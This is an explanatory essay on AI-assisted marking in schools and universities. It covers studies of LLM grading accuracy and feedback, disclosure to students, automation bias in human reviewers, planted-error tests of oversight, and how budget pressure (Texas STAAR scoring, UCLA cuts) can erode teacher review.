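An AI that marks a piece of work badly can still help a teacher comment on it. In *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and OpenAI's o3-mini each marked 30 students' answers to a difficult five-part proof question in an undergraduate course on economics and computing.

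The two human graders gave the solution the same quality level 87% of the time. The AI agreed with the graduate assistants 67% of the time and with the undergraduates 63%. On the last part, which depended on the earlier ones, the human graders agreed on 93% of answers, but the AI agreed with either of them on only 33%. The AI often identified real mistakes but penalised them more heavily than the human graders did. It also required steps that the course allowed students to skip, and marked some proofs down for using a different method from the instructor's.

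Thirteen other teaching assistants then ranked the comments without knowing who had written them. They could also choose to write their own. Where both human markers had left a comment, the AI's came first in 28 of 81 rankings, just ahead of the graduate assistants' 25, though it also came last in 23. Where neither human had commented, the rankers preferred to write their own in 60 of 112 cases. They valued the AI's detail when an answer had major errors, but found its comments wordy when the answer was largely correct.

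Strictness does less harm in a draft comment because the teacher can cut a list of possible flaws down to the ones that matter. The study tested a 2025 model on one question, and current models may mark such proofs much better. But someone still has to tell the model which steps a course lets students skip.

A larger experiment in a machine learning course separated marking from commenting. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) had 11 teaching assistants finish marking each answer before they could see any AI-drafted comment. Drafts then appeared for a randomly chosen half of the 88 students' answers. Comments were optional in this course and had been rare in the past.

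The drafts raised the share of answers that received a comment by 10.8 percentage points, to about a third. Students found the comments about equally useful, rating them 3.48 out of 5 with drafts and 3.47 without. Three course experts compared 105 pairs of comments without knowing which had been written with AI help. They preferred the AI-assisted comment in 65 pairs and the other comment in four. The teaching assistants spent about 10 seconds longer per answer when they had a draft. They also said the draft would have made them lower the mark on 3.9% of answers, so markers can notice something they missed when they check a comment.

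The teaching assistants lost interest in the AI's drafts as the term went on, using them in 60% of their comments on the first assignment and 34% on the last. One admitted to ignoring the drafts near the end of term just to get the marking done. Because the system sent nothing by default, students got no comment when a tired marker ignored the draft. On a platform that fills in the comment box automatically, they would instead get a comment that nobody had read.

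### Removing automatic return

A comment can mislead a student without containing an error, as Swanson (2026) found in *I Built an AI Grading Tool*. Swanson, an engineering teacher, came back from two days of school trips in 2024 to about 450 unmarked assignments. In the past he would have recorded only credit or no credit, and a student who had practised something wrongly would not have been told. He built a tool to mark designs, code and photographs of physical work against his own mark scheme, and eventually let it return marks and comments without any action from him.

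Then a student told Swanson how happy he was with an encouraging comment, which had motivated him to redo the work. Swanson had never seen the comment. It contained no errors and by most standards was a success, but the student believed that his teacher had looked at his work and thought well of it.

In April 2026, Swanson removed automatic return, along with the automatic marking of late work. The AI now puts every proposed mark and comment on a dashboard, where he can edit, override, reject or return it. He says review must involve checking the work against the mark scheme and taking responsibility for the result.

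The new dashboard lets teachers review comments before students see them, but it cannot ensure that they do. At one minute each, 450 assignments would take seven and a half hours to review, yet Swanson still describes the process as fast. He gives no figures for how long he spends or how often he changes a draft. If a teacher used the dashboard to return everything in one pass, the process would be the same as under the old system, apart from an extra click.

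Student complaints also catch some of the tool's errors. A few times it has taken off points for work it couldn't read, usually because the student's image was cropped or the handwriting was too faint. When the students complained, Swanson checked the work and restored the points. He finds that students challenge the AI much more readily than they would challenge him. One of his administrators also wanted the syllabus to mention the tool, and the teacher to re-mark any contested work by hand.

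### What teachers and students think

Many of the objections to AI comments are about the possibility that teachers might stop reading students' work. Doyle and colleagues interviewed 12 teachers in England, most of them with little experience of AI, and held focus groups with nine students aged 13 to 17. The teachers had tried or seen a demonstration tool, while the students had only heard a description. One secondary teacher said students would no longer feel invested in a piece of work if they thought a teacher would just put it through an AI marker. A student also said motivation would drop if "no one's ever going to check it". Other teachers worried about losing track of what their classes understood.

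The interviewees also saw possible benefits. One student said that a teacher with 30 pieces to mark in a couple of days might rush, and that an AI could be more thorough. The group was small and mostly described what they expected to happen, so the interviews are better evidence of what students value than of how AI comments affect them.

Students who had received such comments were more relaxed. In the machine learning course, all nine students interviewed wanted a person to oversee the feedback, but most couldn't tell which comments the AI had helped to write. *SlideItRight* (2025) compared several kinds of feedback on open-ended questions. It found that 87.5% of students who received AI comments considered them actionable, compared with 68% for human comments, but only 50% trusted them, compared with 82% for human comments.

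Some teachers refuse to use AI for written comments. Edutopia's *A Case for Human Evaluation of Student Work* (2026) is by an English teacher with almost 200 students, who regards two decades of reading students' writing as the best professional training available. To save time, this teacher reads the first class's work while later classes are still writing, reuses common comments from a library and gives whole-class lessons on frequent problems. A round of individual comments can still take weeks, and students sometimes get only a score so that the work comes back sooner. With AI drafts, those students might have received some comments.

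### Whether to tell students that AI drafted a comment

The main argument against telling students that an AI wrote their feedback is that they may ignore good advice. *Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026) cites an earlier study in which students rated the same feedback less favourably after learning that an AI had written it. The label "AI-generated" can also mislead students about who judged their work if a teacher has rewritten most of the draft.

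Morris and Maes's own experiment shows both the appeal and the risk of putting a human name on AI comments. They gave 148 adults a coding tutorial with AI-written comments, but told 50 of them that the comments came from a human teaching assistant. Those who believed this, or were unsure, spent more time on the task than people who received AI-labelled comments after the same delay, but the difference did not meet the stricter statistical threshold the researchers had set in advance.

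The other 23 of the 50 didn't believe it. They spent less time and wrote simpler code than people who knew the comments came from an AI. This comparison is exploratory because the participants sorted themselves into believers and doubters, though the two groups started with similar coding experience. The human label was also false, since nobody had reviewed the comments. A teacher who has done a proper review isn't deceiving anyone in this way, but students can't see the review and may recognise the AI's style. If they suspect the teacher did nothing, even a properly reviewed comment may lose its value.

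Telling students that AI may have helped with their comments does not seem to make the comments useless. The Michigan students knew that their teaching assistants used an AI tool, though not which comments it had suggested, and they still revised their essays well. Students in the machine learning course also knew that some comments might be AI-assisted. Neither study had a comparison group that wasn't told, so disclosure may still have had some negative effect.

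Telling students how an AI marker was tested and how accurate it is may help less than teachers hope. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 155 computing students, randomly divided into two groups. Both groups knew that an AI was marking their practice answers, but only one learned how the developers had tested it and how accurate it was. That group rated the AI's accuracy higher (0.90 compared with 0.59 on a scale from −2 to 2) but was no more willing to let it mark a test.

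*Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) suggests briefly disclosing what the teacher checked and changed, because a bare AI label hides that work. Swanson similarly recommends replacing "AI may be used" with a statement that AI drafts the comments and marks and the teacher reviews them. A fuller note might read, "AI drafted these comments. I read your essay, removed two points and added the last one." A school can supply standard wording, but only the teacher knows whether it accurately describes the review of a particular essay.

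### Sending practice comments without review

The best argument for skipping the review is that students may otherwise get no comments, or get them too late to use. Swanson's 450 assignments would have come back without comments, and even with AI drafts, about two thirds of the answers in the machine learning course received none. On practice work, a student who gets a comment within a minute can try again while still thinking about the problem. Both groups in Orgill and colleagues' study preferred immediate AI feedback to delayed human feedback.

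Faster feedback helps only if students use it. In the Washington classrooms that Tian and colleagues followed, an average of 8.7% of students submitted work more than once. Some teachers allowed only one attempt, so the figure probably understates students' interest in revising, but it is still low.

Students are poorly placed to catch the worst marking mistakes. Orgill and colleagues describe a 2023 study of errors by marking software. Students learned less when the software accepted wrong answers, partly because they were unlikely to notice the mistake. Rejecting right answers affected only some students. A student who receives undeserved criticism has a reason to reread the work and complain, but undeserved praise gives them no reason to do either. The teacher also loses the chance to see what the class has misunderstood.

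A second AI could screen the comments before students see them. Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeanLLM*, trained one to do this for comments on computer science assignments. Their best version matched human experts' judgements of quality 79.8% of the time. It could filter out many weak comments, but it would still sometimes disagree with the experts, and it has no more information about the students than the first AI.

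Releasing comments immediately is easiest to defend for short practice questions with clear right answers, where the comments come without a mark and are labelled as unread by the teacher. The teacher should then read a sample before the next lesson, including some comments on answers the AI judged correct. If the AI has praised the same mistake in ten students' work, the teacher can correct it with the whole class the next morning.

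## Training reviewers and testing whether they catch errors

Reading a sample of AI comments protects students only if the teacher can recognise a bad one. According to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), exam boards require every GCSE and A level examiner to mark a sample of real answers to the required standard before starting, even though examiners have on average taught for 20 years and examined for 10. None of the rules on AI marking described earlier requires a teacher to pass a similar test before approving an AI's marks.

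### What to teach

Reviewers most need to know where their own school's tool goes wrong, for example, that it marks the best essays about 12 points too low, gives credit for keywords used without understanding, or writes explanations that contradict its marks. A general warning that AI can make mistakes gives them nothing to look for. The AI may also have ignored part of the work, and Williamson points out that, without further evidence, nobody could know whether it had based its mark on only the first half of a student's response. A school can find many of its tool's errors by running it on last year's scripts, which already have agreed marks, and can then use the worst examples in training.

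The same scripts can show teachers why they should judge the work before looking at the AI's mark. The trainer gives half the staff an essay with an AI mark of 52 and the other half the same essay without a mark. If the first group's average is several marks lower, the teachers have seen anchoring in their own marking. With only a dozen teachers, the gap could be due to chance, so the trainer should repeat the exercise with four or five essays.

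Teachers also need a rule for when to override the AI's mark. With a points-based mark scheme, they should change the mark whenever they can't find a credited point in the work, or find one that the AI missed. Essays are harder because several marks may be defensible. A department could agree to accept a difference of up to three marks unless it crosses a grade boundary, and to have the teacher reread the essay if the difference is larger. Teachers should not simply average the two marks. If a lecturer thinks an essay deserves 72 and the AI gives it 62, the lecturer should settle on 67 only if something in the essay justifies it.

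To record a disagreement, the teacher only needs to note the two marks, the final mark and a short reason, such as "AI missed page 3". Writing the reason is worth the few seconds it takes because it can help the school find faults. If four teachers write "AI missed page 3" in the same week, the fault is probably in the scanning, and the school should stop using the tool on that paper until someone has investigated.

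### What existing programmes require

NCFE, which awards vocational qualifications in England, sets some of the most specific requirements in *Using AI with confidence*, which covers summative work that staff in schools and colleges mark themselves. Schools and colleges must train these assessors to use AI ethically and effectively, to protect students' data and to understand how AI-assisted marking affects teaching. They must also tell assessors how to resolve disagreements with the AI's marking and who to go to if they can't. Assessors must review every submission in full, although NCFE accepts that this will reduce the time saved. The school or college must also audit the AI's output for errors and bias.

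The guide also lists optional steps that schools and colleges "could" take, such as documenting tests of the AI system before use, agreeing shared prompts, and recording how the assessor verified the output. It sets no minimum training hours and does not require a test of whether assessors can spot a wrong mark. A college could probably meet the training requirement with a slideshow, and neither the college nor NCFE would know whether the training had worked.

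The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), comes closer to checking the reviewers themselves. *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI systems of all kinds, calls for trained and qualified reviewers with manageable caseloads, and for a log of every override with the reason for it. It also suggests optional "mystery shopping", in which the organisation gives reviewers misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful.

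The three researchers behind the Greek experiment are developing a course for teachers on overseeing AI, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the three, says telling people that AI can be wrong isn't enough, and that trainers must "show them specifically how and when their judgment is likely to go astray". Schools shouldn't excuse their most technologically confident teachers from such a course, since these teachers deferred more to AI in the experiment.

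### Whether warnings work

A warning is the simplest kind of training. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments with an invented disease. Participants used tissue images to decide whether each patient had the disease, based on whether dark or light cells were in the majority. A simulated AI recommended an answer for 60 images and was wrong on 10, all with a 60 to 40 split in favour of the same colour.

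In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, one read that 80% were correct, and one read nothing about accuracy. The second experiment (198 people) and the third (243) used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The third also included people who worked without AI. The table shows how often participants misclassified the images on which the AI was wrong.

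| Experiment | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 29% | Not tested |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 30% | Not tested |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The group that read "80% correct" had an error rate of 20%, which did not differ significantly from the rate for the group that read "20% wrong". The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third, where warned participants still made eight times as many errors as those without AI.

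Knowing how often the AI was wrong didn't protect people either. In the first experiment, the students who got no warning later estimated its error rate at 22%, fairly close to the true 17%, yet they followed its bad advice more than any other group. They might have done better if someone had told them which images to distrust, but Vicente and Matute didn't test that.

The participants then classified more images without the AI. In the third experiment, those who had used the AI without a warning misclassified 24% of the same kind of image, compared with 15% for the warned group and 6% for people who had never used it. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the people who had never used the AI. If something similar happens in marking, teachers who review AI marks for weeks may start to mark like the AI, so a department should have someone else do its blind checks.

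These experiments were very different from marking. The participants weren't doctors, no patient was at risk, and anyone could see the right answer by looking at the colours. An essay has no such obvious answer, so a teacher might rely on the AI more, though a teacher also has expertise that these participants lacked. One important similarity is that the AI kept making the same mistake, as AI markers do with the best essays.

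In another study, Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people classify shapes and judge whether images were real or AI-generated, using AI advice that got worse over time. Telling participants to question every piece of advice had hardly any effect on how they used it and tended to worsen their performance, according to TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*. Participants noticed the growing number of errors without the instruction.

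### Whether lessons work

A short lesson about AI can make people reject more good advice without protecting them from bad advice. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their final year of school to read one of two texts. The longer text explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, and included screenshots of real mistakes. Students took an average of 4.3 minutes to read it. The control group read only a general introduction. Both groups then saw ChatGPT's solutions to eight maths puzzles, half of them wrong, and chose whether to accept each one.

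| | With the lesson (19 students) | Control (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Correct answers rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |

Only the difference in the second row is statistically significant. Across both rows, students who had the lesson made the right choice 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the control group. The study had so few students that it could have missed a modest benefit from the lesson. Puppart and Aru also cite earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce reliance on wrong advice, including a 2023 study of a five-minute text on AI literacy.

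The task partly resembles AI-first review because accepting the answer was easy and checking it took work. But the students were solving puzzles, not judging someone else's work, and they lacked a teacher's training in the subject. Four minutes of reading is also a weak test of training in general. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a two-hour workshop improved how middle-school students used AI in a science task, at least in the short term.

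The closest evidence on trained professionals comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

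These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who got error-free advice. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about twice as large. The trial had no untrained group, so the gap may have been even larger without the training. But the trial does show that bad advice can still mislead professionals after 20 hours of training, which is far more than most schools could spare. Marking is a different skill, but the physicians had to weigh written evidence in a similar way, and they had 12.5 minutes for each case, about as long as a full review of an essay takes.

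Long experience also helps reviewers catch AI errors, but very experienced reviewers still miss many. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

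None of these studies involved training teachers to review AI marks, so a school can't assume its own course will work just because a similar one worked elsewhere. Training teachers on the tool's known errors looks more promising than giving them a general warning, but this is an untested guess.

### What time and override logs show

Time per script is the easiest thing to measure. An approval after 90 seconds means that the teacher didn't read all of a 1,500-word essay. A long time doesn't show that the teacher did read it, because they may have left it open while doing something else. The department should look at the spread of times as well as the average, since an acceptable average of 10 minutes could come from spending 18 minutes on half the essays and two on the other half.

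More time doesn't always produce better decisions. In the Estonian study, students who took longer accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more correct ones.

The override rate is just as easy to collect but much easier to misread. Suppose two departments each review 1,000 scripts, and neither changes a correct mark.

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI marks | 50 | 200 |
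| Wrong marks that reviewers correct | 40 | 40 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong marks that reach students | 10 | 160 |

The override log can look the same in a department with a good AI and attentive reviewers as in one with a poor AI and reviewers who miss most of its mistakes.

A falling override rate is also hard to interpret. The Michigan teaching assistants overrode the AI much less on the second essay. The researchers attributed this to a clearer mark scheme, but the log would have looked the same if the assistants had stopped checking.

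A very low override rate should still prompt questions. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) explains the ICO's warning that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with an AI and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its output. The law has changed since then, but asking for evidence of a real assessment is still sensible. A department shouldn't respond with a target for overrides, though, because reviewers can meet it by changing marks that were fine.

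### Blind re-marking

Blind re-marking would quickly show the difference between the two departments. Another teacher marks a random sample of scripts without seeing the AI's mark or the approved mark. In a sample of 100 scripts from each department, the teacher would find an average of one wrong approved mark for Department A and 16 for Department B.

Exam boards use a similar method for longer answers. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016), a report for Ofqual, describes how boards give randomly chosen responses to two examiners, who mark them independently. Some boards give the student the higher mark unless the two marks differ too much, while others use the more senior examiner's mark.

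A department can allow for ordinary disagreement between markers by comparing the gaps between approved marks and blind marks with the gaps between two teachers who both mark without AI. It has reason to suspect the review only if the gaps between approved and blind marks are larger.

The sample can also provide a catch rate if the system has kept the AI's original marks. In Department A, however, 100 scripts would contain only about five AI errors. The more accurate the AI is, the more scripts someone has to re-mark to measure how often reviewers catch its errors.

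### Planted errors

A school can plant errors to test reviewers without waiting for the AI to make mistakes. It alters the AI's mark or comments on some of the scripts it gives reviewers, and counts how many of these errors they correct.

Exam boards use a similar check called seeding. Senior examiners agree the marks for some real answers, and the board mixes these answers into an examiner's work without identifying them. Rhead and colleagues found that seeds typically made up about 5% of the work. The Welsh exam board WJEC has examiners mark eight seeds for each question, according to its *Marking of examination scripts*. Because these examiners see no suggested mark, seeding tests whether they can mark but not whether they can resist a wrong suggestion, which is what a planted error tests. A teacher-first review can test both. If the teacher's own mark was right and the final mark is wrong,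 the AI's output probably changed the teacher's mind.

A planted error has to be larger than the usual disagreement between teachers. On physics questions in 2015, examiners matched the agreed mark on 94.7% of seeds and came within one mark on 99.4%, calculated from figures in Rhead and colleagues. A two-mark error would stand out on those questions but could be defensible on a 25-mark history essay. The department should also decide in advance what counts as a catch. If the right mark is 72 and the planted mark is 60, a teacher who changes it to 63 has noticed something but hasn't corrected the error.

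Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors. The catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 36% to 81%. The reviewers might be missing one error in five or nearly two in three. To narrow the margin to about 10 points either way, the department needs this many planted errors:

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 92

Reviewing 92 scripts with planted errors takes more than 15 hours at 10 minutes each. If 5% of scripts contain a planted error, the test needs about 1,840 scripts in total, or 15 lecturers with 120 essays each. A small department can combine results from several terms. The uncertainty is still somewhat larger than the formula suggests, because some lecturers catch more errors than others and some errors are harder to see. For an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the share of errors caught from 60% to 75%, the department needs about 150 planted errors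 before the training and another 150 after it.

The test should include scripts that the AI is known to have marked correctly. Suppose that before training, reviewers catch 12 of 20 errors and wrongly change 2 of 20 correct marks. After training, they catch 15 errors but wrongly change 7 correct marks. They catch more errors, but mostly because they now change more marks overall, as the Estonian students did.

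Features that make an AI more convincing can make reviewers less likely to catch its errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians judged whether the sources an AI cited supported its answers. When they thought a source did, they took up correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise, but resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92% otherwise. The physicians weren't randomly assigned to see supporting sources, so other differences between the answers may explain part of this. A platform that quotes lines from the essay to justify its mark could well affect teachers in a similar way, and a test would need both right and wrong marks to detect both effects.

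### Keeping planted errors away from students

In exam-board seeding, the student receives the mark that the senior examiners agreed, whatever the examiner under test decides. A school can apply the same principle:

1. A senior teacher marks the chosen scripts and writes the comments that the students will receive.
2. Someone who isn't reviewing replaces the AI's output on those scripts with a wrong mark or a false comment.
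3. The reviewers deal with the scripts as part of their normal batch.
4. The system discards their decisions on these scripts and substitutes the senior teacher's marks and comments.
5. Before releasing the batch, somebody compares it with the list of planted scripts.

If the platform releases each comment as soon as a teacher approves it, the school shouldn't plant errors in live work. Anonymised scripts from an earlier year are safer, since no student is waiting for the result. In a small school, where teachers may recognise last year's essays, two schools could swap scripts after checking that they may share them. The school should also keep planted errors out of any data the tool learns from, because they could make its future marking worse.

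### Whether the tests are surveillance

Teachers may reasonably object to a system that hides test scripts in their marking and times their reading. Exam boards have used hidden test scripts for years, but examiners know this when they take on the work, and they are paid to mark strangers' scripts. A class teacher can't easily turn down the marking, and the manager who sees the results may also decide on promotion. If an examiner's mark for a test script is far from the correct one, the board may stop them from marking until they have retrained. That would be too harsh for a teacher who has missed two planted errors in a pile of homework.

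Individual reviewers also see too few planted errors to be judged by how many they catch. A lecturer with 120 essays would get only six at the exam boards' usual rate. If the lecturer caught three, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would run from 12% to 88%, too wide to compare one person with another. Pooling the results across a department can show whether its review works.

Without a test, the school is asking students to trust a review process without knowing whether it catches errors. The school must keep secret which scripts contain planted errors, but it can tell staff that it plants them, agree the rules with their union, report results by department, and keep both the results and the time logs out of appraisals. Reviewers also need to know that nobody will penalise them for overriding the AI, a condition the ICO set out in 2019.

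Teachers' test results should not be completely anonymous. If a teacher approves a planted zero on a good essay, they may also have approved real errors in the same batch, and the students affected are owed a recheck. Exam boards may recheck an examiner's earlier marking for this reason. A school could let one person outside the teacher's line of management see individual results and order a recheck, while the head sees only the totals.

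A school that isn't ready for hidden tests can reasonably start with an open one. At a training session, teachers all review the same 20 scripts, knowing that some contain errors, and then discuss what they missed. They will probably be more alert than usual, so the result will probably overstate how many errors they catch in routine reviews. If they still miss errors in eight of the 20 scripts, the school has evidence that its routine reviews miss errors too, without having planted any in live marking.

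## How time savings can lead to less teacher involvement

Reviewers who can spot a wrong mark still need paid time to look for it. The worry about AI marking is that institutions will cut this time because the AI appears to have saved it, without ever deciding that teachers should stop reviewing. The argument has five steps:

1. AI shortens marking.
2. Managers count the hours saved.
3. They use those hours for larger classes or other duties, or pay fewer markers.
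4. Teachers have less time to review each piece of work.
5. The rule that a teacher must approve every mark stays in force, but teachers no longer have time to follow it properly.

This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. A head of department who is short of money and sees a report of 150 spare hours would need a good reason not to use them.

The evidence for the first step is reasonable, although the careful trial in Brussels found a saving of only about a quarter, with a wide margin of error. The second step is plausible because companies advertise their tools by the hours they save. Watkins's *The Dangers of using AI to Grade* quotes a testimonial from a teacher who reported finishing a day's grading in an hour with a tool called Brisk. If a day is eight hours, that is a saving of 87%, the same as a lecturer gets by skimming each essay for two minutes. The teacher may have been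 marking work that is much quicker to check than essays, but a manager reading the testimonial can't tell.

### An invented department

Suppose a department has 1,200 essays to mark and pays for 300 hours of marking, or 15 minutes per essay. It tries an AI marking tool for a term. The lecturers review the AI's marking quickly, taking 7.5 minutes per essay, and the department concludes that the tool halves marking time. It budgets 150 hours for the next year. But a full review takes 10 minutes per essay, so the lecturers need 200 hours to review every essay fully.

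| | Hours | Minutes per essay |
|---|---|---|
| Marking by hand | 300 | 15 |
| Full review of the AI's marking | 200 | 10 |
| Budget after the trial | 150 | 7.5 |
| Same budget with 20% more students | 150 | 6.25 |

The lecturers can respond in three ways. First, they can read less of each essay. If they still spend one minute on the mark and three on the comments, they have 3.5 minutes for reading, which is enough for 875 of the 1,500 words. Second, they can review 900 essays properly and approve the other 300 unread. Third, they can do the missing 50 hours unpaid, which protects the students. If staff record only the hours they are paid for, the department's records will show 150 hours whichever option they choose, and the manager will think the budget was right.

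The shortage also affects the marks. Suppose the AI gets 8% of the essays wrong, or 96, and reviewers correct 70% of the wrong marks they see. If they fully review every essay, they correct 67 and miss 29. If they leave 300 essays unread and the errors are spread evenly, they correct only 50, and 46 students get a wrong mark. With the missing 50 hours, reviewers would have corrected 17 more marks, at about three hours each. A department could reasonably decide that this is too much time for weekly exercises but worthwhile for final exams. This department never made that decision because it measured only how long the reviews took.

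The department treated a quick review as a complete one. If it had timed full reviews during the trial and set the budget at 200 hours, it would still have saved 100. Any growth in student numbers makes the problem worse. With 20% more students, lecturers barely have time to read each essay and have none to check the AI's comments.

### Texas's state tests

Texas is a large-scale example of the third step, because the state adopted automated scoring partly to avoid paying more human scorers. In 2023 it redesigned its STAAR school tests to include six to seven times as many written answers. Mike Morath, the state's education commissioner, had argued to lawmakers as early as 2022 that combining automated and human scoring would keep the new tests within budget, according to The Austin Chronicle. The state first used the scoring engine in December 2023 and extended it to the main tests in spring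 2024.

State officials have given different figures for the effect on human scorers.

| Reported in | Human scorers in 2023 | Human scorers in 2024 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | About 6,000 | Fewer than 2,000 expected | $15–20 million a year |
| May 2026 | About 15,000 | Almost 10,000 fewer | About $9.8 million net |

The first row comes from The Texas Tribune (2024) and the second from The Austin Chronicle. Both accounts imply that the state cut the number of scorers by about two thirds, though they may count scorers differently and the first was a forecast for 2024. In October 2026 the agency's spokesperson said that scoring by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost $15–20 million more a year (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*). The size of the saving is uncertain, but the state clearly hired far fewer people.

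These people were temporary scorers working through a contractor, so the cuts did not directly change how much student work classroom teachers read. The savings may also have helped Texas keep written questions. Jose Rios, the agency's director of student assessment, told The Texas Tribune that the state wanted to keep as many of them as possible, but that they took "an incredible amount of time to score". With human scorers alone, Texas might have had to pay more or go back to more multiple-choice questions.

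The engine is the older kind, trained on answers that people have scored. It scores every answer, and the software then sends some to people, including a random sample of about 10%, answers with unusual features and those where the engine's confidence is low. The people who score these answers don't see the engine's score, so it can't influence them, and their score becomes the final one. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the engine alone scored 72.2% of almost 9.7 million reading answers in spring 2024, or roughly seven million, with no person checking those scores individually.

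The agency's study found that every question met its accuracy criteria on the random sample. The engine did poorly on the answers in which it had low confidence, which suggests that the software was sending people the answers that needed human marking. The study isn't independent evidence, because it describes the work of Cambium, the company that supplied the engine. But it covers the whole spring test, and its method is much stronger than asking people to approve scores they can see.

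### What happened when Texas schools asked for a person

School districts can ask the state to have a person rescore an answer, and they have asked much more often since the state introduced the engine. Menchaca reports 2,758 requests for reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. In 2026 the state raised more than 13,300 scores, or about one for every five requests. Requests had tripled since 2025 but corrections had only doubled, so a smaller share of requests succeeded.

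A person had given the original score in 42% of the corrected cases, and the engine in 58%. These figures help answer a question the Dallas dispute left open, whether rescoring raises automated scores more often than human ones. People had scored only about a quarter of all answers, so their scores were overrepresented among the corrections. This doesn't prove that the engine is better, because the software sends people the most difficult answers and districts choose which tests to challenge. But the engine's larger share of the corrections isn't evidence that machine scoring is more prone to error.

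*STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026) reports that rescoring changed the scores of fewer than 0.5% of all open-ended reading answers. This is a minimum for the number of errors, because the state rescored only the answers that districts asked it to. A separate correction in September 2026 gave about 27,200 students extra credit for very short typed answers that the engine had not scored (Menchaca, 2026, *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*), so these shouldn't be counted among the engine's mistakes.

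Districts now pay some of the cost of human scoring. In 2024 the state charged $50 for a rescore but waived the fee if the score went up. The Dallas Express reported that Arlington's school district paid more than $200,000 for human rescoring. According to the Star-Telegram, six of its schools gained a letter grade in the state's ratings after an appeal. The state can take over districts with persistently low ratings. A district that can't afford thousands of requests is less likely to find scoring errors.

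The fourth and fifth steps of the argument haven't happened in Texas. The state never promised that a person would approve every score, and the share of answers scored by people hasn't visibly shrunk. The Texas Education Agency requires at least 25% of answers to go to human scorers, and press reports still put the figure at about a quarter in 2026. The 2024 study suggested that one group of unusual answers might no longer need human scoring, because the engine and people agreed on them so often. It also discussed sending people more answers of other kinds to keep the total at 25%. The fixed minimum seems to have protected human scoring so far. David DeMatthews, a professor of educational leadership at the University of Texas, told The Austin Chronicle that he worried about monitoring over time because "people stop checking."

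### Cuts and strikes at universities

In the best-known university case, a dean suggested using AI during a strike. A union representing about 3,000 graduate students at Boston University went on strike on 25 March 2024. On 27 March, Stan Sclaroff, the dean of arts and sciences, emailed colleagues with ways to keep courses running. One was to use generative AI tools to "give feedback or facilitate 'discussion' on readings or assignments", as GovTech reported. The Daily Free Press, the student newspaper, obtained and verified the email.

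Critics saw this as an attempt to replace the strikers. Times Higher Education's *US university suggests AI could help 'offset' striking instructors* (2024) described the aim as offsetting some of the lost labour. The university disputed the criticism, according to Inside Higher Ed, and told GovTech that AI was one of about a dozen options. It denied believing that AI could replace its graduate workers. The reports show that a senior manager thought of using AI to cover for missing teaching staff within two days of needing cover. They do not establish that any lecturer followed the suggestion, or that any graduate student lost work because of it.

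For 2025–26, the mathematics department at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) stopped paying graders and reduced teaching assistants' guaranteed work from 20 hours a week to 10. *UCLA math department TA, grader cuts spark concern over student learning, support* (Natividad, 2025) attributes the cuts to the university's budget and doesn't mention AI. The department would have needed almost $3 million more to employ assistants at the old level.

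These cuts give some idea of what students lose when markers go and nothing replaces them. Professors had nobody to mark homework, so they set more quizzes instead. One lecturer reduced homework from 20% of the course grade to 5%, and worried that students would reach their first midterm without realising what they didn't know. Terence Tao, a professor in the department, said his assistants normally told him which ideas students found difficult. He feared that without them he would learn about problems too late to help.

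Institutions may also cut staff first and then turn to AI to cope. Times Higher Education's *Academics risk ‘losing craft of feedback’ if outsourced to AI* reports that universities are increasingly looking to AI to reduce workloads amid job cuts. In the same publication's *Assessments face ‘standardisation’ as cuts hit academic workload*, one academic said cuts to teaching assistants and support staff had led to an "unbelievably larger amount of work for assessments". The Information reported, in an article about universities looking for ways to reduce costs, that UCLA's management school has been developing tools that might automate some of what teaching assistants do.

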